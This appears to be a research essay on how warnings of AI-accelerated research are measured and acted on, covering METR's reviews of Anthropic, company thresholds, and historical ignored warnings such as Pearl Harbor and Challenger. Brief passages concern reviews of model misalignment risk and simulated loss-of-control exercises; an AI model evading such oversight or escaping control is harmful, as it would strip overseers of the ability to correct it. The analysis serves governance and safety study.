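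Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If it has found methods that double its pace, publishing them could help rivals do the same, with no guarantee that their safeguards would keep up. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers at least know what kind of information is missing.

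METR wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. METR could show the index, but its judgment that AI caused most of the acceleration rests largely on material nobody else can check. Trusting METR justifies giving its conclusion more weight than the index alone would, but a reader without that trust has only the estimates, which range from 1.1 to 2.9.

### Three companies, three thresholds

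Other developers would judge the same evidence differently. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from the frameworks they published in 2025.

| Company | Threshold based on the pace of progress | Would a doubled pace meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the fastest earlier pace, plausibly because of AI | About at the threshold |
| Google DeepMind | AI has caused progress to accelerate substantially from historical rates | Probably, though the company gives no number |
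| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No |

OpenAI's level also covers an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, so a model could reach it without a fivefold speedup. Even so, if the three companies had the same model and the same pace of progress, only some of them might have to respond.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all three frameworks. An assessor would choose a measure of AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and test whether a new model breaks that trend. Companies could set stricter thresholds. The researchers argue that their minimum already covers the language of all three.

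In METR's results, an assessor who used only Anthropic's models would have found a near doubling, while one who used every developer's models would have found a much smaller change. Either choice is defensible, but a company that chooses after seeing the results can pick the answer it prefers. A common procedure agreed beforehand would prevent this, although it could also lock in a poor measure.

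A threshold based on the pace of progress also has a built-in delay, because an assessor needs several models to establish a pace. Suppose the pace doubles every year, starting from the old pace, and an assessor averages it over the past twelve months. After *t* years, for any *t* of at least one,

average pace = 2^t / (2 × ln 2) ≈ 0.72 × 2^t

The true pace reaches twice its old level after 12 months, but the average does not reach that level until almost 18 months, when the true pace is 2.8 times the old one. Averaging over three months would cut the delay from almost six months to about six weeks, but record-setting models have arrived about once every three months, so the assessor might be judging the trend from a single model.

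OpenAI calls its measure of progress a lagging indicator in its framework, and requiring several months of sustained speed reduces false alarms but delays the signal further. Anthropic's definition can give an earlier warning because it includes expected progress. Anthropic has forecasts of its future models' scores, and METR has seen them. But forecasts leave more room for judgment, so it matters even more who makes them.

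### What an outside judge can change

METR's reviews show that an outsider can improve a company's reasoning. In May, METR found a counting mistake and a gap in the argument of Anthropic's report, and it prepared a second review because Anthropic planned to revise the report. In November, METR told readers that Anthropic's private estimate was much closer to the threshold than the public wording suggested, which no one could have discovered from public documents alone.

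The terms of METR's work have varied. They appear in METR (2026), which summarizes tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, and in the notes to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which checks Anthropic's case that its models would not pursue harmful goals of their own.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
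|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 before release (September 1) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days with the model | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment section of the August report (October 20) | Anthropic's internal report | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| Acceleration assessment (November 5) | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information, and did |

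Anthropic made the most redactions in the assessment where METR had the most access. This may be unavoidable, since a company that shares its most sensitive data will want to control what becomes public. So the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. Anthropic has also announced better access for evaluators, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect future work to have different terms.

Independence is harder to guarantee. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Refusing payment does not remove the other ways a company can influence an evaluator. A second team working from the same data would be a useful check, especially on the guess of 80 percent.

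METR's finding also did not oblige Anthropic to declare a crossing, and under the rewritten policy even a declared crossing does not force the company to stop development. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports. According to The Next Web, the trust had not asked for one when the August report came out.

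Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then see the evidence that METR had to leave out, ideally without passing it to rival developers. They would need specialists to interpret it, because much of the redacted material has several plausible readings, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together.

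## Why are warnings ignored after they appear?

METR's reviews of Anthropic published a warning, but no rule required anyone to act on it. Many warnings lead to no action even after someone has noticed a change and reported it. A warning can fail at five points between evidence and action, and fixing one does little to fix the others. Better measurement, for example, will not help leaders who already accept the data but have no plan for using it.

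| Point of failure | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| The signal is ambiguous | Competent analysts with all the data disagreed at the time, or gave the event a low probability |
| Decision-makers do not believe their analysts | On the same date, the analysts' written estimate was high and the leaders' was low |
| Decision-makers believe the warning but have no step to take | The leaders' own forecasts changed, but budgets, schedules and duties did not |
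| Action is costly, so the organization reinterprets the threshold | The definition changed after the evidence came close to it and before the action was due |
| Earlier false alarms have reduced trust | The same kind of signal got a stronger response before the false alarm than after it |

This evidence has to date from before the outcome, because people who know what happened remember their earlier doubts differently.

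### Signals hidden among noise

Japan's attack on Hawaii in December 1941 surprised the US government even though it could read secret Japanese codes. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, argues that the true signals lay among many others that pointed elsewhere. In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where warships were moored in Pearl Harbor. The request looks like a warning now, but Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, so analysts had little reason to single out Hawaii.

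Even a direct warning did not prevent mistakes. On November 27, 1941, the US Navy sent its Pacific commanders a war warning that named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as possible targets. The army in Hawaii received a similar message and prepared for sabotage. It parked its aircraft close together so that they would be easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb.

Wohlstetter blames noise for the missed warnings at Pearl Harbor, while Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor Estimating*, blames a faulty stereotype of the Japanese. If Northridge is right, analysts without the stereotype would have seen the attack coming in the same messages, whereas Wohlstetter's explanation implies that they would probably have missed it too. Nobody can test this now, because everyone knows where the attack came.

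The best-documented reason people were slow to recognize faster AI progress after April 2024 is that the evidence was ambiguous. METR's researchers wrote at the time, in March 2025, that the new pace was hard to distinguish from noise.

### Leaders who dismiss their analysts

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that major intelligence failures come mainly from leaders' psychology and less from analysts missing the data. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it.

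Betts doubted that any simple rule could fix this. A US Senate committee found that decision-makers before the 1974 Cyprus crisis had paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. Officials made the opposite mistake before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, disregarding warning signs because they contradicted finished analysis that played down the chance of war. A rule to trust the analysts would have helped before the Cyprus crisis but hurt before the 1973 attack.

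Leaders can also accept a warning about technology but reject what it implies for their business. Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti studied the camera company Polaroid in *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia* (2000), using interviews and company records. Polaroid saw digital photography coming, and by 1989 it was spending 42 percent of its research budget on digital imaging. By 1992 it had a working prototype of a high-resolution camera, but it did not sell one until 1996. Its senior managers had built their careers on selling cameras cheaply and making the profit on film. Newer staff wanted to make money on the cameras, but the senior managers did not believe a business without film could be profitable.

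Polaroid's plans depended on an assumption about where its profits came from, and years of spending on the new technology did not change that assumption. One company's history can't show how often this happens, and the researchers already knew the outcome when they studied it. Still, the prototype and the research spending are strong evidence that ignorance of the technology was not the problem.

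Among the AI cases, Chegg fits disbelief best. Its chief executive is on record telling investors that ChatGPT had had no effect. Its leaders had also reportedly refused to fund automated answers, but their reason for refusing is an inference. Google's refusal to release a chatbot in 2021 looks similar but fits disbelief less well, because people can fear a product's errors and still believe that customers want it.

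### Belief without a response

Some leaders accept a warning but do not know how to act on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because forecasts do not show how a decision would change the outcome. A minister who learns that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still does not know whether spending more money would reduce that to 10 percent. The paper recommends conditional forecasts, which estimate the outcome under each choice.

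In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people cannot bring themselves to act before they are certain the moment has come, and by then they have usually missed it (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). He also blamed responsibility assigned so vaguely that nobody acts. Everyone can believe the warning and still assume that somebody else is dealing with it.

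The European Commission may have been unable to respond to warnings about AI because its budget was already committed. Its president said in a 2025 speech that most of the money had been allocated, but that doesn't show whether the Commission would otherwise have spent it differently. It is even harder to tell why governments didn't respond to reasoning models, because neither a government that didn't believe in the change nor one that had no plan for it would leave a record.

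### Thresholds that move

An organization can avoid expensive action by deciding that the evidence falls within normal limits. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the classic account of this. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas escaped past rubber seals in one of its booster rockets.

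Engineers had first found damage to a seal after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They studied the damage, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety, and accepted a small amount of damage as normal. When they found more damage after later flights, they compared it with this new standard instead of the original one. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules at each step, and rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule.

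Ambiguous evidence also played a part. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the forecast cold. NASA managers challenged the evidence because a seal had also been damaged on a warm day, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The discussion had focused on flights with damage. When the presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights, the link between cold and damage became much clearer. All four launches with seals at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

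People may also delay because they stick to a failing course when they chose it themselves. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's financial vice president. Half chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research, and the other half learned that a predecessor had chosen. In each half, some students then read that the chosen division had done well, and the rest read that it had done badly. All the students then split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave that division about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the previously chosen division between $8 million and $10 million.

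This result is famous, but later researchers have had trouble repeating it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists one failed replication and one with mixed results. In the failed replication, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021), 365 participants put more money into the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's result. So an analyst should not assume that a chief executive ignored a warning out of loyalty to an earlier decision.

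Anthropic is the clearest AI case of a moving threshold. The documents show that it narrowed a security requirement shortly before it took effect, and redefined its threshold for AI research while approaching it. Both changes can be defended on other grounds, and it is an inference that the pressure Karnofsky described caused either one. Comparing all of a company's revisions would help test that inference. If revisions made near a threshold nearly always reduce what the company must do, while those made far from one sometimes reduce it and sometimes increase it, the burden of complying is probably driving the revisions near thresholds.

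### False alarms and lost trust

In May 1973 Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, thought an attack was likely, but none came. According to a note in Betts's article, Elazar complained that he had lost credibility and could no longer argue effectively against intelligence officers. In October he could not persuade his colleagues of the danger. Betts got this evidence secondhand from another scholar, but it fits lost trust better than ordinary disbelief, because the Israeli command had rated the danger higher in May than it did in October.

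One false alarm justifies trusting a warning system less, but not ignoring it altogether. Suppose leaders think a system is equally likely to be good, with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in any quiet period, or bad, with a 60 percent chance. After one false alarm, they should be 86 percent sure it is bad. Suppose they also put the chance of a real threat at 20 percent, and either kind of system catches 90 percent of real threats. The next alarm should still raise their estimate to about 30 percent, down from the 39 percent it would have justified before the false alarm.

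There is little direct evidence that organizations dismiss correct warnings about AI because earlier ones were wrong, and none of the cases examined here documents it. Some people do distrust AI forecasts, as when critics accused Todd of repeating hype and scientists asked the Commission's president to withdraw a prediction. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 could lead developers to dismiss a later, correct warning if they come to believe the alarm was false.

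### When it is reasonable to ignore an alarm

Leaders who ignored a warning may have judged it correctly on what they knew. A planner can update the odds that a change is real (the chance that it is, divided by the chance that it isn't) with each new alarm:

new odds = old odds × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

Suppose the planner thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI progress has sped up (odds of 0.25). The test detects 90 percent of real changes and has the 38 percent false-alarm rate from the earlier simulations. Each alarm then multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.38, or about 2.4, and each result without an alarm multiplies them by 0.10 / 0.62, or about 0.16.

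| Evidence so far | Probability that the change is real |
|---|---|
| None | 20 percent |
| One alarm | 37 percent |
| Two independent alarms | 58 percent |
| Three independent alarms | 77 percent |
| One alarm, then an independent test with no alarm | 9 percent |

After one alarm, the change is still more likely to be imaginary than real. Whether to act depends on the stakes. Acting is better than never acting when

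probability × loss that action would prevent > cost of action

If the action costs half as much as the loss it would prevent, the planner needs a probability above 50 percent and should act only after a second alarm. If it costs a twentieth as much, the threshold is 5 percent, so the planner should have acted before any alarm, when the probability was 20 percent.

The planner can also wait for another test. Suppose that acting costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $30 million. At a 37 percent chance that the change is real, the expected loss from never acting is about $11 million, so acting at once is slightly better. If a second test is due in three months and the delay does $2 million of damage when the change is real, the expected cost of waiting for the result is only about $7.5 million. Waiting is the best choice unless the delay would do more than about $9.4 million of damage.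 Delaying a safeguard that takes years to build may well do that much damage, but delaying an office lease probably will not.

This defense of waiting depends on how much the second test adds to the first. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies the same reasoning to Pearl Harbor, with an analyst who must choose between alerting a decision-maker and waiting for more evidence. It allows for both independent and correlated signals. Suppose a second test uses much of the same data as the first, so that it has an 80 percent chance of repeating a false alarm and a 95 percent chance of confirming a correct one. Two alarms then raise the probability to only 41 percent. Such overlap is a problem for AI because the main measures of progress cover many of the same models.

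An organization that ignores one alarm for these reasons should be able to say what result would change its mind. After a third independent alarm, the probability that the planning assumption has broken reaches 77 percent, and the false-alarm rate no longer justifies inaction unless acting is very expensive.

### Hindsight and forgotten warnings

Knowing the outcome makes a warning look clearer than it was, which is a problem for an investigator who reads a company's old emails after a disaster. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated the reported ending as more likely than the others did, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it. Knowing the ending also changed which facts in the account they thought had mattered.

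*Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) draws two propositions from Betts's work: accurate signals are always present before a major intelligence failure, and such failures are inevitable. If the first is true, finding an accurate signal in the files is not evidence of negligence, because an investigator would find one after any major failure.

Warnings that people rightly ignored are much harder to find than warnings they should have heeded. Betts repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues predicted war and he disagreed. "I was only wrong twice," he reputedly said. If he made one forecast a year, he was right about 96 percent of the time but missed both world wars. The story is usually told at his expense, but it also shows that his colleagues were wrong about 45 times.

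Successful warnings also go unrecorded. In *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo notes that a disaster that does not happen attracts no attention, and that one can rarely prove that a forecast prevented it. A correct warning can even discredit the people who gave it. If an enemy cancels an attack because the defenders have mobilized, the prediction looks wrong. Likewise, a laboratory that installs a safeguard in time may later face complaints that the danger never materialized.

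Pearl Harbor, Challenger and Polaroid are famous because they ended badly, so they can show how warnings fail but not how often they do. A fair study would list warnings before anyone knew which were right, and follow all of them. For AI, the list would have to include the late-2024 reports that progress had hit a wall and the fall in chip shares in January 2025, both of which organizations were right to ignore.

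### What could make organizations act

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect governments to keep neglecting international AI rules until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. Their report for the British policy institute Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, attributes the deadlock to competition between countries and companies, not to a lack of foresight. They recommend that governments prepare institutions, treaty drafts and emergency powers now, and set conditions for using them.

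The WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017 is an example of an ignored warning. The malicious software infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service (NHS) £92 million. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March, but many organizations had not installed the update. Britain's National Audit Office found that the NHS's technology agency had sent alerts about the fix in March and April. The health department had no formal way to check whether hospitals had acted on them. The department had a plan for responding to an attack but had not tested it locally, so at first it was unclear who should lead.

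The WannaCry attack supports both naming an owner for each warning and rehearsing the response. The warning was clear and a fix existed, so better forecasting would have added little. But one case cannot prove that either measure would have prevented the failure, and the evidence from other cases is mixed.

Who the owner is also matters. Staw and Jerry Ross advised companies to let someone other than the original decision-maker decide whether to continue a failing project. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this advice on 123 employees with managerial experience at an engineering company. The employees read that the company had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget trying to win a sale that it would probably lose. They could stop, or risk the remaining $40,000 on a 20 percent chance of recovering everything. Half read that they had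 approved the budget, and half that a predecessor had. The researchers also varied whether the feedback praised or criticized the original judgment.

| Who approved the budget | Feedback | Chose to continue |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | Critical | 9 of 29 |
| The employee | Favorable | 21 of 31 |
| A predecessor | Critical | 15 of 30 |
| A predecessor | Favorable | 11 of 28 |

Overall, 50 percent of those responsible for the budget continued, compared with 45 percent of the others, so changing the decision-maker made little difference. Feedback affected the responsible group much more than the others. Barton and colleagues concluded that companies should keep the original managers and present disappointing results to them bluntly. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the two groups read differently worded choices, which may have caused part of the effect. Everyone in the experiment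 also received accurate information, whereas managers who expect blame may hide bad news.

Holding people accountable for how they decide, rather than for the result, also looked promising in an experiment by Staw and Itamar Simonson. But FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* reports that later researchers copied the method as closely as they could and did not find the effect. Any technique that makes managers quit sooner also risks making them abandon a successful course too early, which *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) describes as another common and potentially expensive mistake.

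The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, ran two exercises that simulated people losing control of an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that the exercises exposed a gap in how participants understood the consequences. The group now proposes warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a failure that corrective measures cannot contain. But it leaves detailed responses to later publications, so an official who declared level 3 today would still have to work out what to do.

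Organizations may also find a gap and not fix it. Exercise Cygnus, Britain's 2016 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, showed that the country was not prepared for a severe one. The government had not carried out many of the exercise's recommendations when COVID-19 arrived. A rehearsal is more useful if someone has a deadline for fixing the problems it reveals.

Independent reviewers address a different problem, which is that organizations judge for themselves whether their thresholds have been met. METR's reviews of Anthropic improved the company's assessments, but there is weaker evidence that reviewers change decisions. Betts considered devil's advocates and competing teams a mixed blessing, because they strengthen wrong arguments as well as right ones and leave a busy leader to choose between experts. Reviewers will help most when the organization has decided beforehand what it will do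 if they disagree with it.

The main argument for building institutions before a crisis is that they let governments respond faster. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the response to the 2008 financial crisis partly to central banks, finance ministries and the G20, which already existed. They contrast it with COVID-19, when the World Health Organization also existed but had no power of enforcement and governments blamed one another. An institution therefore needs authority and trust as well as being in place beforehand. The quick move to post-quantum encryption in December 2026 fits their argument, since the standards were ready before the warning came.

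Their three cases are poor evidence that institutions make governments heed warnings sooner, because in each the harm had already begun. Britain's cybersecurity center existed before WannaCry and helped coordinate the response, but hospitals had still not installed the update. New bodies can also create obstacles. The CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of a later book by Betts, describes his objections to a 2005 proposal for more centers that combine intelligence from several agencies. He feared they would reduce competition between analysts and become entrenched bureaucracies that kept information to themselves.

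One reform after the 2008 crisis does connect a warning to an action. International regulators score the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do. A bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. The bank supplies the data, but it cannot redefine the threshold when its score gets close to it.
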